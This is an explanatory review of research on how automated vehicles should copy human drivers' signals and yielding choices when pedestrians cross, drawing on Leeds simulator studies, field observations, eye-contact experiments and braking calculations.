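# What automated vehicles should copy from human drivers when they meet pedestrians

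## The crossing encounter and three ways to copy a driver

An automated vehicle is a vehicle whose software does all the driving, at least in some places and conditions. It is called driverless when no human driver sits inside. On city streets, these vehicles often meet pedestrians who want to cross in front of them. Most such meetings end with one party yielding, which means slowing or stopping so that the other can pass first. Traffic lights often settle who goes first, but at an unsignalised crossing, which has no lights and may or may not have painted markings, the vehicle and the pedestrian have to settle it themselves. Traffic psychologists and vehicle engineers have spent about a decade studying how the software should behave there, and many propose that it should behave like a human driver. That proposal can mean several different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence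 for another.

In *Using distributed simulations to investigate driver-pedestrian interactions and kinematic cues* (2024), Yang, Lee and colleagues at the University of Leeds linked two simulators to study how human drivers and pedestrians interact. A driver sat in a car cab inside a projection dome, while a pedestrian walked about in a room whose walls and floor displayed the same virtual street, and each could see the other move. The pedestrian waited behind a bus stop, hidden from the driver. When a beep sounded that only the pedestrian could hear, they stepped up to the kerb. At that moment the car was three, four, five, six or seven seconds away. This is the time gap, the time an approaching car needs to reach the crossing point at its current speed.

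With a four-second gap on this road, which had a 30 mph limit, the car is about 54 metres away when the pedestrian reaches the kerb and looks. The driver, who until now had an empty pavement ahead, sees a person at the edge of the road. Drivers in this position either barely slowed, at around 0.17 metres per second squared, or braked at about 3, with little in between. Ignoring the driver's reaction time, after one second the braking car would be doing 23 mph and the other nearly 30, but their positions would differ by less than a metre and a half. After two seconds, when half the gap has gone, the speeds would be 17 and 29 mph and the difference in position still under six metres. A pedestrian who waits to be sure the car is braking may lose the chance to cross, while one who steps out after the first second is relying on a change of speed seen almost head-on.

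Then the driver or the pedestrian commits to going first. A driver who meant to carry on has to brake if the pedestrian steps off the kerb, and one who was slowing down may decide to go if the pedestrian hangs back. Yang and colleagues concede that cause could run either way in their data, since braking that seems to have prompted a pedestrian to step out may have been a response to that step. Kalantari, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Who goes first?*, analysed the same 1,279 encounters and found no collisions, though in under 1% the driver had to brake harshly or swerve. At zebra crossings, the striped kind where British pedestrians have priority, every pedestrian went ahead of the car once the gap reached five seconds. Without a zebra, the probability that the pedestrian went first was just above 0.8 even at seven seconds.

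Braking is an implicit cue, meaning information carried by how a vehicle or person moves. Other implicit cues are speed, distance, the moment the brakes come on, the dip of the car's nose, a drift to one side of the lane and a pedestrian's step towards the kerb. An explicit cue is a sign someone makes to communicate, such as a wave, a headlight flash or a lit message. The distinction matters more without a driver, because an empty seat offers no eye contact. *Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model* (2025) starts from the loss of eye contact and examines how a car can show through its motion alone that it is yielding.

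### Who has priority

The law only partly settles who gives way. In the Highway Code, the official road rules for Great Britain, "MUST" marks a legal duty and "should" marks advice. Breaking a "MUST" rule is a criminal offence. Ignoring a "should" is not in itself an offence, but lawyers can use it in court to establish liability. Under Rule H2, added to the Code's *Introduction* in January 2022, drivers MUST give way to a pedestrian on a zebra crossing but only should give way to one waiting beside it. The advice to pedestrians, in the Code's *Rules for pedestrians (1 to 35)*, is to wait until the traffic has stopped or the road is clear. The driver's legal duty to give way therefore begins only when the pedestrian steps onto the crossing, but a pedestrian who follows the advice won't step out in front of a driver who hasn't stopped. Away from crossings and junctions, the advice to pedestrians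 is simply to let the traffic pass and wait for a safe gap.

California's rules depend less on painted markings. Section 21950 of the California Vehicle Code (*2023 California Code*) requires drivers to yield to pedestrians in any marked crosswalk and in any unmarked crosswalk at an intersection, meaning the unpainted part of the road where people cross at a corner. The California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* gives the same rule in everyday language. Anywhere else, under *Vehicle Code section 21954*, pedestrians must yield to any vehicle close enough to be an immediate hazard, though drivers still owe due care. A driver is therefore legally required to yield at an unpainted corner but does the pedestrian a favour by stopping fifty metres further along. Software that has learned when to stop from one street or country will not automatically have learned the rule for another.

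### What "drive like a human" can mean

A car that copies signals shows what it intends through the same movements and signs that drivers use. For example, it brakes when a yielding driver would, and as firmly, so that a pedestrian can recognise that it is yielding. A car that copies choices gives way as often as human drivers do, and to the same people. Imitation learning is a way of building the software. Engineers record human driving, pair each traffic scene with what the driver did next, and adjust the program until its output matches the record.

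Yang and colleagues touch on all of these within a page or so. They want automated vehicles to use the implicit cues that people already exchange, they suggest training algorithms on the patterns found between humans, and they mention the argument that such vehicles should at least negotiate the road as "(good) human drivers" do. Copying only the good drivers requires some standard other than human driving, such as the law, to decide which choices are worth copying.

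A car can copy human drivers' signals, such as how they brake, without copying their choices, such as how often they give way. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (Tran, Parker and Tomitsch, 2024) covers 31 experiments, in which the car typically either held its speed or slowed along a preset curve. In 22 of them it sometimes yielded and sometimes drove on, and in five it slowed down in every trial. Suppose an engineer gave a car of this last sort the braking that the Leeds drivers used when they gave way at four seconds. A pedestrian who met it once would see an ordinary driver stopping. A pedestrian who met it every morning on a road without a zebra would find that it always stopped. The Leeds drivers did not always stop on such roads, where they slowed by only 0.18 metres per second squared on average, against 0.68 at a zebra.

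Conversely, a car could yield exactly as often as the average driver, but brake so late or so gently that nobody at the kerb could tell it was yielding. Imitation learning copies signals and choices together, because a recording of a driver contains both. Engineers who want only one have to select the recordings or add something to the training.

The main reason to imitate human drivers is that pedestrians already know how to read their driving. They have years of practice with braking cars, so they can understand an automated vehicle that brakes the same way without learning new signals.

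The main reason against copying the average driver is that human drivers often fail pedestrians. Some do not give way even where they know they should, because they are short of time or see the person too late, and software that matched the average driver would repeat these failures. Lee and Domeyer, in *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions*, favour basing vehicle design on human behaviour but warn that what people normally do often differs from what would be best.

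These two reasons conflict less than they seem to, since one is mostly about signals and the other mostly about choices. A designer could accept both by building a car that brakes like a human driver but yields as a better driver would. However, pedestrians have also learned roughly how often cars give way, and they use that expectation to judge whether a slowing car is slowing for them. If cars start yielding more or less often, pedestrians may interpret the same braking differently.

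### Four kinds of evidence

Researchers can put cameras or observers at a crossing and record what people do. The advantage of this method is that it captures natural behaviour. Kalantari, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Validity of Multiparticipant Distributed Simulation*, mounted sensors on light poles at two marked crossings in Leeds for a week each. Their algorithm flagged 813 possible encounters between a car and a pedestrian. After checking the video, the team excluded 251, including 131 in which the pedestrian gave no sign of reacting to the crossing before the car got there and 12 in which the sensors had falsely detected a pedestrian.

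The main weakness of recordings is that they make it hard to work out causes. A driver in a hurry arrives faster, which shortens the time gap, and may also be less willing to stop. Short gaps and few stops will then appear together, and researchers can't tell from any amount of footage how much of the failure to stop came from the gap and how much from the driver. They can sort the recordings by speed or distance afterwards, but not by the driver's temperament, which they never measured.

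Simulation deals with this directly, because the experimenter sets the gap. In most virtual-reality studies, a single participant faces a programmed car. In a distributed simulation such as the Leeds one, a human also drives the car. But Tran and colleagues note that people take more risks when no real car can hurt them, and that participants wearing headsets have overestimated the speed of approaching vehicles.

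The 562 street encounters that passed the check allow a rare test of how much the simulator distorts the results. At the crossing most like the simulated one, the share of pedestrians who went first followed a similar pattern in both settings as the time gap grew, with a correlation of 0.938. That is somewhat weaker evidence than it sounds, because the correlation rests on five points, one for each time gap, and longer gaps should bring more crossings anywhere. At five seconds, the share was significantly lower on the street than in the simulator. Kalantari and colleagues blame sensor errors or unknown confounders. They may be right, but their explanation means doubting the real-world data that were there to test the simulator.

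The quantities matched less well. Drivers who gave way lost 4.49 seconds on average in the simulator and 2.56 on the street, perhaps because the experimenters had asked both participants to imagine being late for an important meeting. The simulator's pedestrians, all aged between 19 and 34, also walked more slowly than people outside, probably because they felt less at risk. Simulation therefore seems fairly reliable for finding the direction of an effect, such as shorter gaps making pedestrians hold back, but not for measuring its size.

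In a Wizard-of-Oz trial, a hidden human drives a car that appears to drive itself, usually on a real road. This is a cheap way to find out how people react to a car without a visible driver, and it avoids exposing pedestrians to untested software. But because a human is driving, the trial shows little about how people cope with the odd behaviour of real software.

Many people also do not notice that the driver's seat looks empty. In a German trial that Lee and Domeyer describe, only 18.7% of the pedestrians and cyclists correctly identified the vehicle as automated. In a Dutch trial, 30% of cyclists noticed without prompting that the driver was missing, and 98% did once prompted. Trials like these may find that people treat automated and ordinary cars much alike partly because participants mistook the automated cars for ordinary ones. Studies have tended to find differences in behaviour when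 participants were told about automated vehicles beforehand, and have often found none when they were not.

Robotaxi service, in which companies carry passengers in cars driven by software, is the newest source and the only one in which the car, the street and the risk are all real. It also reveals problems that nobody had thought to simulate. *Walking with Robots* (2026) briefly describes one, the "halting problem", in which a self-driving car stands still in traffic and the people around it cannot tell whether it is yielding to them or has simply stopped. As with any roadside observation, researchers cannot control the conditions of these encounters. A company can also change the software between one month's recordings and the next, a difficulty that studies of human drivers do not have.

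## Eye contact, hand gestures and other deliberate signals

When a driver stops in the road for no obvious reason, people at the kerb can often tell from a wave, a nod or a turn of the head whether the driver has stopped for them. They get no such signals from a driverless car. How much they lose depends on how often drivers make these signals in ordinary traffic, and how often people outside the car can see them.

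Much of the disagreement between studies starts with how they classify signals, because explicit and implicit cues are not always easy to tell apart. Onkhar (2025), in *From sight to insight*, a doctoral dissertation at Delft University of Technology, adopts a test from Markkula and colleagues, under which a signal is explicit only if it does not affect the road user's own movement or perception. A wave is explicit because it affects neither. A glance up the road is implicit because it also shows the pedestrian where the car is. Eye contact is harder to classify. Onkhar treats it as explicit because the pedestrian directs the look at another person, but the pedestrian also learns something by looking at the driver.

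### What observers saw on the street

In November and December 2017, teams of three researchers stood at six places in Leeds, Athens and Munich and recorded what happened when a pedestrian and a car approached the same piece of road at about the same time. Drivers had priority at five of the sites, and the sixth, in Munich, was a zebra crossing. One observer watched the pedestrian, another watched the driver, and at three of the sites the third questioned people afterwards. The researchers made 989 observations and discarded 288 in which the pedestrian and vehicle had not interacted, leaving 701.

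In those 701 interactions, the researchers recorded no driver sounding the horn and two flashing their headlights. They had usable records of the driver's hands in 475 cases, and the driver gestured in 19 (4%) of them. Pedestrians gestured in about 6% of cases, averaged across the six sites, but 89% of pedestrians looked towards the approaching vehicles.

The results differed between cities, but the samples were small. Drivers gestured in 2% of cases at the Leeds intersection, 3% in Athens and 10% (five of fifty drivers) at the Munich intersection. The interviews covered 67 people in Leeds, 63 in Athens and only 14 in Munich. About half of those in Leeds and Athens said they had used no information from the driver, compared with about a fifth in Munich. People in Athens were the most likely to say they had used eye contact to show they wanted to cross, and also the most likely to say they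 had used no information from either the car or the driver. Across the three cities, 27% reported using eye contact to show they meant to cross, and 27% reported that the driver had made eye contact in return.

The researchers calculated what share of the listed options each person had ticked for the vehicle (seven options, such as speed, distance and braking) and for the driver (five options, such as a nod or a hand gesture). In Leeds and Athens people ticked a significantly larger share of the vehicle options, while in Munich the difference was not significant. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because every approaching car has a speed and a distance, but a pedestrian can only use a nod if the driver nods. The results show that pedestrians seldom had a driver's signal to go on, but not how much weight they gave to one when they did.

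The observers' form originally included the category "clearly made eye contact", but they removed it after about a week of trial observations because they could not be certain that eye contact had happened. The finding that road users rarely communicate explicitly therefore covers only horns, headlights and hand gestures. The only evidence on eye contact from these streets is what the pedestrians said afterwards.

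*Agreeing To Cross* (Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2017) analysed 346 short clips from about 240 hours of video filmed through the windscreens of two cars, mostly in the Ukrainian city of Kremenchuk, and coded 654 samples of pedestrian behaviour. It reports that pedestrians used some form of non-verbal communication in more than 90% of cases, and nearly all of it was looking. In 90% of these cases pedestrians gave a look, which typically lasts a second or more and may include eye contact. In the other 10% they glanced at the car for less than a second to check where it was.

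Pedestrians behaved similarly in Kremenchuk, Leeds, Athens and Munich. About nine in ten looked at the traffic, and few used their hands. Rasouli and colleagues classify looking as communication, whereas the European observers counted it as a separate behaviour. Pedestrians' coded responses to drivers also agree with the European counts. Of 162 responses, 138 were changes of movement, such as stopping, slowing down or clearing the car's path. Only 13 were hand gestures and 11 were nods, mostly used to thank or acknowledge a driver or to let the driver go first.

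### Whether a pedestrian can see the driver

The US Department of Transportation advises pedestrians to seek eye contact with drivers to confirm they have been seen. AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues (2019), in *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers*, tested whether pedestrians can follow this advice. They photographed a car at six distances from 5 to 30 metres and in nine lighting conditions, including shadow, glare, sunset and night. The driver looked straight ahead in some photographs and towards the camera in others, and in the rest the seat was empty. The team recruited two groups of 180 people online. One group judged whether there was a driver in the car, and the other judged where the driver was looking. Both groups also had the option to answer that they could not see.

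In 71% of cases, people could not tell whether the car had a driver, and in 87% they could not tell where the driver was looking. At 5 metres, 60% of the answers about gaze were "I can't see", rising to 91% at 15 metres. Once the car was 25 metres away, about 90% could not tell whether anyone was in it. When people did say where the driver was looking, they were right only 60% of the time, while guessing between the two possible answers would have been right half the time.

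Before the test, 66% of participants said they try to make eye contact with drivers when crossing without traffic lights, and 79% believed that pedestrians can see through a windscreen well enough to do it. After looking at a dozen photographs, 53% still believed it. AlAdawy and colleagues suggest that people explain their crossing decisions to themselves afterwards. For example, a pedestrian looks at the windscreen, the car slows, and the pedestrian concludes that the driver saw this and responded.

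They also argue that pedestrians usually decide before they could see the driver. At 25 mph a car covers the last 30 metres in 2.7 seconds and the last 15 in 1.3. They calculate that by then more than 99% of pedestrians who are going to cross would already have started. In the Leeds simulator, too, a car with a four-second gap was still well beyond that range when the pedestrian reached the kerb.

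This arithmetic works for a car that keeps its speed. But AlAdawy and colleagues set out to study cars slowing down for a pedestrian, and a slowing car takes much longer to cover those last 30 metres. If it stops, a cautious pedestrian who has waited can look through the windscreen for as long as it stands there. The photographs also give every kind of lighting equal weight, so glare and darkness count for more than they would on an average daytime walk. The experiment is good evidence that pedestrians rarely see the driver of a car still approaching at normal speed. The evidence is much weaker for a car that has crept to within a few metres, since a minority of people could see the driver's eyes at 5 metres.

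### What a driver's look does

Onkhar tested how pedestrians who can see the driver respond when the driver looks at them. Online, 1,835 people watched animated videos from the viewpoint of a pedestrian at the kerb and held down a key for as long as they felt safe to cross. In 11 of the 13 videos, a small car approached at 13 km/h, braked gently, stood still for about five seconds and drove off. In the other two, it did not slow down. The videos differed in when the driver turned his head towards the pedestrian and when he turned it away.

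How safe people felt depended on changes in where the driver was looking, as well as on whether he looked at them. When the car stopped, people were holding the key to show they felt safe in 31% of trials if the driver had not yet looked at them, and in 50% if he had turned towards them as he began to brake. During braking, people felt safer if he began looking at them as he started to brake than if he had been looking since the car came into view. If he looked away as the car stopped, fewer people felt safe than if he had never looked.

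The car's movement still mattered more than eye contact. When the car did not slow down, eye contact made little difference. When it drove off again, people let go of the key whether or not the driver was looking at them, though slightly later if he kept looking. Eye contact that continues after the driver stops yielding can therefore do slight harm.

These effects appeared only when the car was within 20 to 25 metres. When the driver looked at the pedestrian from the start of the video but turned away as the car began to brake, about 20 metres from the pedestrian, only 38% of viewers' reports mentioned eye contact. The figure was 16% for a video with no eye contact, so some people reported a look that never happened, as AlAdawy and colleagues would expect.

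The Delft and MIT results are harder to reconcile at close range. The animated car stopped with its centre about 14 metres from the pedestrian, roughly the distance at which nine in ten answers about the photographs were "I can't see". Yet nearly everyone who watched the animations noticed when the driver of a nearby car looked at them. The animated driver turned his whole head, which is easier to spot than a shift of the eyes, and Onkhar used a narrow field of view, which made the car look closer. Onkhar accepts that glare, shadow or darkness might hide the driver on a real street. The videos show how a driver's look affects pedestrians who notice it, but the photographs suggest that many pedestrians would often miss it.

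Pedestrians who feel safer do not necessarily cross sooner. In a trial by Faas and colleagues, included in Onkhar's review, 65 participants felt safer in front of a driver making eye contact than in front of one reading a newspaper, but did not start to cross significantly earlier. Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues, with 24 participants, found no significant difference in when pedestrians decided to cross in front of attentive and distracted drivers. Trials this small could miss a modest effect. Still, they give no reason to read the fall from 50% to 31% as meaning that a car without a driver loses a third of its usefulness to pedestrians.

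Onkhar measured how long eye contact lasts by tracking a pedestrian's and a driver's eyes at the same time. Thirty people wearing eye-tracking glasses played the pedestrian in front of a parked car indoors, while a device on the dashboard tracked the driver's eyes. Onkhar defined eye contact as both people looking within four degrees of each other's eyes at the same time. This threshold is generous, since at five metres it includes anything within 35 centimetres of the eyes, but it also has to allow for measurement error. By this definition, eye contact lasted about 0.9 seconds when the pedestrian stood at the kerb and 2.4 seconds while they walked across.

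These people had been told to make eye contact, and the car was stationary, so the durations are probably longer than in traffic, as Onkhar warns. The durations also depend on the method. An earlier analysis of the same experiment, *Algorithmic detection of eye contact in driver-pedestrian interactions* (Onkhar, 2020), found medians of about half a second for standing pedestrians and 1.2 to 1.4 seconds for crossing pedestrians. Repeating the experiment outdoors would be difficult because, in a pilot test, the glasses tracked people's eyes poorly in daylight and glare on the windscreen hid the driver.

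### Encounters where priority is unclear

Deliberate signals play a larger part in recordings from the United States published in 2025. Pipkorn and colleagues, whose findings Lee and Domeyer summarise, analysed naturalistic recordings of drivers and pedestrians at traffic lights, stop signs, zebra crossings and places with no marked crossing. They used hidden Markov models, a statistical method that sorts a stream of observed behaviour into a sequence of underlying states. In 60% of encounters the driver and the pedestrian exchanged cues, usually near the beginning, and later only one of them was still giving any. While both were moving, these exchanges were least common at zebra crossings and stop signs.

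The 60% figure does not contradict the 4% of drivers who gestured in Europe, because Pipkorn and colleagues counted movement and gaze as well as waving. A driver slowing while a pedestrian looks at the car could qualify as a two-way exchange. The European observers would have recorded the same event as a deceleration and a look, with no explicit signal from either side.

*Analysis of Driver and Pedestrian Gesture Use in the Boston Area* (Şahin İppoliti, Weibert and colleagues, 2025) covers only gestures, and only encounters in which the driver yielded. Gestures were more common in ambiguous situations than where signs or signals regulated the encounter. Drivers used them to sort out who should go first, and pedestrians used them to say thank you. The sample excludes drivers who did not yield, who have less reason to wave, so it cannot show how often drivers gesture in traffic as a whole.

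Noonan, Gershon and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Role of Kinematic and Behavioral Features in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction*, found a similar division using a different method, inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goals that would best explain people's behaviour. At designated crossings such as zebras, the features that mattered were time gaps, changes in acceleration and whether the pedestrian paused. Where there was no designated crossing, distance and two-way gaze mattered more.

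A gesture can be rare overall and still common where people need it. In a hypothetical set of 100 encounters, ten are ambiguous, and drivers wave in three of those ten but in only one of the other ninety. A study of all the encounters would report gestures in 4% of them, while a study of only the ambiguous ones would report 30%. The European count and the Boston finding can therefore both be right.

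Speed probably matters too. Most of the European sites had a limit of 50 km/h, and the researchers expected more explicit communication on slower roads and in deadlocks. Schneemann and Gohl, cited by Onkhar, found that more than half of pedestrians in a 30 km/h zone tried to make eye contact with drivers. The European observers dropped this category because it is hard to tell from outside whether a pedestrian is trying to make eye contact or just looking at the car, and the same problem weakens Schneemann and Gohl's figure.

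Nathanael and colleagues, whose work Onkhar's dissertation reviews, fitted drivers on urban roads with eye-tracking glasses. Pedestrians looked towards the car in 65% of interactions, but the driver also looked at the pedestrian's face in only 11%. The researchers judged that eye contact alone settled who went first in almost all of those cases. That is a strong claim, because the pedestrians could also see the car's speed. Eye contact was uncommon, even though two-thirds of people told AlAdawy and colleagues that they seek it.

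### What a car without a driver would have to replace

In most encounters on ordinary city roads, automated vehicles need to copy very few of a driver's deliberate signals. AlAdawy and colleagues conclude that a driverless car can take part in these encounters largely as other cars do, because pedestrians were not relying on the driver. Onkhar, who found an effect of eye contact, calls it a "should-have" because pedestrians can cross without it but feel safer with it, and some replacement would help to keep them as comfortable as they are now. The two disagree less than they seem to, since AlAdawy and colleagues are discussing the decision to cross and Onkhar is discussing how safe pedestrians feel.

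Slow, close encounters are harder. A pedestrian who is unsure whether a driver has noticed them can use a look from the driver as confirmation. A driverless car may provide some of that confirmation by braking in a recognisable way, but it can't signal by braking once it has stopped. If the pedestrian then hesitates, a human driver can wave them across. The car needs an equivalent signal, either a movement or an exterior light, but only for the minority of encounters that reach this point.

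The Delft videos suggest that any such sign should begin when the car begins to brake, since a look that started then had the strongest effect. They also suggest that it should end before the car sets off, because people were slower to withdraw when the driver was still looking at them. Viewers also rated a driver's eye contact as most intuitive when he kept it up while the car stood still and ended it as he drove away.

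Some of what drivers do with their eyes is not worth reproducing in an automated vehicle. Onkhar co-authored a survey of 3,857 drivers about eye contact between drivers. Some respondents said that, to get the right of way, they deliberately avoid eye contact or pretend not to have seen the other driver.

Drivers also receive signals. In a field experiment by Guéguen and colleagues, cited by AlAdawy and colleagues, significantly more drivers stopped at a crosswalk when the pedestrian looked them in the eye than when the pedestrian looked over their head. Software could respond to a look in the same way, but about nine in ten pedestrians look at the traffic anyway, so a look alone is weak evidence that someone means to cross now. Hand gestures are rarer and more specific. Pedestrians mostly use them to say thanks, which needs no reply. But Rasouli and colleagues also recorded pedestrians who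 gave way to a car that had slowed or stopped, often with a wave of the hand. If the software misses this gesture, the car will keep waiting for someone who has already decided to let it go.

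## Braking and lane position as signals

A pedestrian who gets no wave or look from a driver can still watch what the car does. Drivers and driving software both control when the car starts braking, how hard it brakes, where it stops and how far it moves sideways in its lane, so most proposals to copy human signals focus on these actions.

The start of braking is usually the first sign that a driver has seen the pedestrian and means to wait. Harder braking makes that sign clear sooner.

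Firm braking also makes a car's nose dip. *Automated vehicles that communicate implicitly* (Sripada, Bazilinskyy and de Winter, 2021) describes an experiment in which Dietrich and colleagues exaggerated the dip, removed it or triggered it before the braking began. Pedestrians generally disliked all three changes and said they expected the dip to match the braking. Engineers therefore have little to gain by faking the dip, since real braking produces the right one anyway.

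Drivers can also signal by where they stop. They may stop well short of the line to show that a pedestrian can cross, or close to it to claim priority, according to work by Risto and colleagues cited in *What driving style makes pedestrians think a passing vehicle is driving automatically?* (Bazilinskyy, Sakuma and de Winter, 2021). Sideways movement is harder to interpret, because drivers also move over just to leave room.

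### Braking at once or braking late

A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) is 55.6 metres from a waiting pedestrian when it is four seconds away. If the driver wants to stop three metres short, the car has 52.6 metres to brake. A car that brakes steadily from speed *v* to rest over a distance *d* decelerates at *v*²/(2*d*) and takes 2*d*/*v* seconds to stop, because its average speed is half of *v*.

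If the driver brakes at once, the car has to slow at 1.8 metres per second squared and stops after 7.6 seconds. If the driver holds speed for 1.5 seconds first, the car travels 20.8 metres before braking. It then has to slow at 3 metres per second squared and stops after 6.1 seconds in total.

| Seconds elapsed | Brakes at once: speed and distance left to the pedestrian | Waits 1.5 s: speed and distance left to the pedestrian |
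|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 km/h, 56 m | 50 km/h, 56 m |
| 1 | 43 km/h, 43 m | 50 km/h, 42 m |
| 2 | 37 km/h, 31 m | 45 km/h, 28 m |
| 3 | 30 km/h, 22 m | 34 km/h, 17 m |
| 4 | 24 km/h, 15 m | 23 km/h, 10 m |

Braking at once gives earlier evidence that the car is stopping. After one second, a car that brakes at once is already 7 km/h slower, while one that brakes late is still moving like a car that isn't going to stop. The late-braking car stops 1.5 seconds sooner, which is exactly how long its driver waited. It covers 20.8 metres at full speed during that wait, and the same distance would take three seconds at the average speed of a braking car.

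Whether early or late braking is better for the pedestrian depends on what the pedestrian is waiting for. A pedestrian who follows the Highway Code and waits until the traffic has stopped can set off 1.5 seconds earlier when the car brakes late, but one who goes as soon as the car is clearly slowing does better when it brakes early.

Suppose this second person needs to see 1.5 seconds of braking and then takes 3.2 seconds to walk across the lane. If the driver brakes early, the pedestrian is clear after 4.7 seconds, while the car is still more than ten metres away and moving at 19 km/h, so the driver can release the brake and carry on. If the driver brakes late, the pedestrian is clear after 6.2 seconds, when the car has already stopped. The real difference may be smaller because firm braking is easier to see. Even so, the driver who brakes early may lose less time, although a full stop would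 have taken them longer.

Tian, Tzigieras and colleagues (2023) compared almost exactly these two ways of stopping in *Deceleration parameters as implicit communication signals for pedestrians' crossing decisions*. Thirty people stood in the Leeds pedestrian simulator as a driverless car approached at 25, 40 or 55 km/h, three or six seconds away. The car braked at once, held its speed for a while and then braked harder, or did not brake at all. From 55 km/h at three seconds, it decelerated at 2.7 metres per second squared when it braked at once and 5.7 when it braked late. Pedestrians crossed earlier when the car braked at once, and judged more accurately whether it was yielding. The braking was programmed in advance, so pedestrians stepping out could not have caused it.

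Dietrich and colleagues found that pedestrians started to cross earliest when the car braked both early and hard. But if the driver in the example braked at 3 metres per second squared from the start, the car would stop more than 23 metres short of the pedestrian. To avoid this, the driver has to ease off the brake partway, and a pedestrian who has just seen the car slow down may then wonder whether the driver has changed their mind about stopping.

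### Braking in the linked simulators

Yang and colleagues provide the most detailed record of what human drivers do in this position. Their 32 drivers and 32 pedestrians worked in fixed pairs but never met. Each pair completed all ten combinations of time gap and crossing type four times, giving 1,279 trials after one was lost to a technical fault. The road had a central island, so pedestrians crossed only one 4.5-metre lane. The driver saw the pedestrian as a moving figure made of simple shapes, one for each tracked part of the body.

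For each encounter the team calculated the driver's average deceleration from the moment of the beep. When the gap was five seconds or less, the averages clustered around two values, one near zero and one high. When it was six or seven seconds, drivers mostly kept nearly the same speed. The table gives the most common values in metres per second squared. The last column gives the steady deceleration a car at the 30 mph limit would need from the start to stop at the crossing, which is its speed divided by twice the time gap.

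| Time gap | Drivers who barely slowed | Drivers who braked hard | Steady braking needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 0.05 | 3.61 | 2.2 |
| 4 s | 0.17 | 3.00 | 1.7 |
| 5 s | 0.16 | 2.59 | 1.3 |
| 6 s | 0.03 | none | 1.1 |
| 7 s | 0.04 | none | 1.0 |

Drivers who gave way braked between 1.6 and 1.9 times as hard as a prompt, steady stop would have required. Reaction time must explain part of this, since drivers who start braking later have to brake harder. Drivers may also have waited to see whether the pedestrian would hang back, which would fit the instruction to imagine being late for a meeting. A car that copied these drivers would brake late and hard, but the pedestrians Tian and colleagues tested did better with a car that braked early.

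The near absence of intermediate braking may also be partly due to the simulator. In *How Do Human-Driven Vehicles Avoid Pedestrians in Interactive Environments?*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had ten drivers cover about 980 kilometres on the streets of a Chinese university campus. From 1,274 encounters, they kept 98 that involved a single pedestrian away from junctions, traffic lights and speed bumps. Drivers did not brake in 38.8% of these. They braked mildly (0.23 to 0.62 m/s²) in 8.2%, moderately (0.70 to 1.48 m/s²) in 36.7%, and severely (1.81 to 3.08 m/s²) in 16.3%. Mild and moderate braking, which the Leeds drivers mostly skipped at short gaps, therefore made up more than four in ten encounters.

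Speed accounts for much of the difference. In the encounters that Sun and colleagues describe individually, the campus cars were travelling at 23 to 31 km/h. At 28 km/h, a car four seconds away can stop by braking at less than 1 metre per second squared, so a stop takes only moderate braking. The campus drivers also had not been asked to imagine that they had a meeting to get to.

### How pedestrians responded to the braking

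In Leeds, drivers' average deceleration was 1.03 metres per second squared when the pedestrian went first and 0.09 when the pedestrian stayed at the kerb. The cases where the pedestrian went first again fell into two clusters. In one, the driver braked at around 2.9 metres per second squared, and braked hardest about 22 metres from the pedestrian. In the other, the driver slowed by only 0.18 and braked hardest about 72 metres away. When the pedestrian stayed at the kerb, the slight braking peaked about 32 metres away. Yang and colleagues conclude that pedestrians cross in response to braking that is late and hard or early and soft, but often hold back when it is late and soft.

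Late, hard braking is plausible as a signal, though it is unclear whether the driver or the pedestrian moved first. Early, soft braking is more doubtful. A car at the 30 mph limit is only 67 metres away at a five-second gap, so a peak at 72 metres must come from the six- and seven-second gaps. A pedestrian with that much time can cross whether or not the car slows. Braking at 0.18 m/s² also reduces the car's speed by just over 1 km/h in two seconds. These pedestrians were probably responding to the long gap rather than the slight slowing.

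The way the team cut the recordings adds to the problem. They stopped measuring the driver at the pedestrian's first step if the pedestrian crossed, but continued until the car had passed if not. Any later braking, when the car was closer, is therefore missing from the encounters in which the pedestrian crossed. On average, the hardest braking came 50.5 metres away when people crossed and 33.6 metres away when they did not. Some of that difference would appear even if pedestrians ignored braking.

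Where there was no zebra crossing, drivers often braked late and softly, about 20 metres from the pedestrian, apparently in case the pedestrian stepped out, and then drove on. Pedestrians understood this and stayed where they were. An automated vehicle that brakes lightly whenever it is unsure about a person at the kerb would do so far more often than human drivers, and people might learn to ignore the braking or start stepping out in front of the vehicle.

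Yang and colleagues also asked whether pedestrians were responding to the road markings or the driver. In a statistical model that also included the time gap and the number of earlier encounters, a zebra crossing multiplied the odds of the pedestrian going first by about 250. When they added the driver's deceleration, the distance at peak braking and the sideways movement, the zebra crossing no longer had a significant separate effect. They conclude that the driver's response, particularly the braking, supersedes any cue from the infrastructure.

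That conclusion is too strong. The second model also allows the zebra's effect to change with the time gap, and this term is significant. The separate zebra term therefore describes the effect at a gap of zero seconds, which no trial had. When the two terms are combined, the published coefficients still give roughly ten times the odds of crossing at a zebra when the gap is three seconds, and more at longer gaps. Drivers brake harder at zebras, which partly explains why people cross there, but pedestrians also seem to trust the stripes themselves, particularly when time is short.

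The same 64 people filled in questionnaires on their appetite for intense experiences and on how much weight they give to other people's interests. Kalantari and colleagues found that, at crossings without a zebra, kinematic cues did more than either trait to determine who went first. This helps designers, because an automated vehicle can measure its own speed and distance but not a pedestrian's personality.

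### Moving sideways in the lane

Many drivers believe they signal with their position in the lane. Yang and colleagues cite a focus group in which drivers reported moving towards the middle of the road to stop pedestrians from crossing. They also cite a survey by Fuest, Michalowski and colleagues (2018), in which 58% of drivers said they do this when they do not intend to yield. The survey is part of *Using the Driving Behavior of an Automated Vehicle to Communicate Intentions*, whose main experiment was a Wizard-of-Oz trial with 30 pedestrians. The pedestrians took as long to recognise the car's intention when they could see a driver as when they could not.

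Drivers in the Leeds simulator moved away from the pedestrian by an average of 0.24 metres when the pedestrian did not cross and 0.15 metres when the pedestrian did. Yielding drivers also moved away on average, although the study's abstract describes them as deviating towards pedestrians. The two averages differ by nine centimetres, and nobody has shown that a pedestrian can see that in an approaching car. Yang and colleagues suggest that drivers carry over a habit from walking, in which the person who gives way passes behind the other. But a driver who means to pass someone at 30 mph also has reason to leave more room than one who is about to stop, and that alone could produce the difference.

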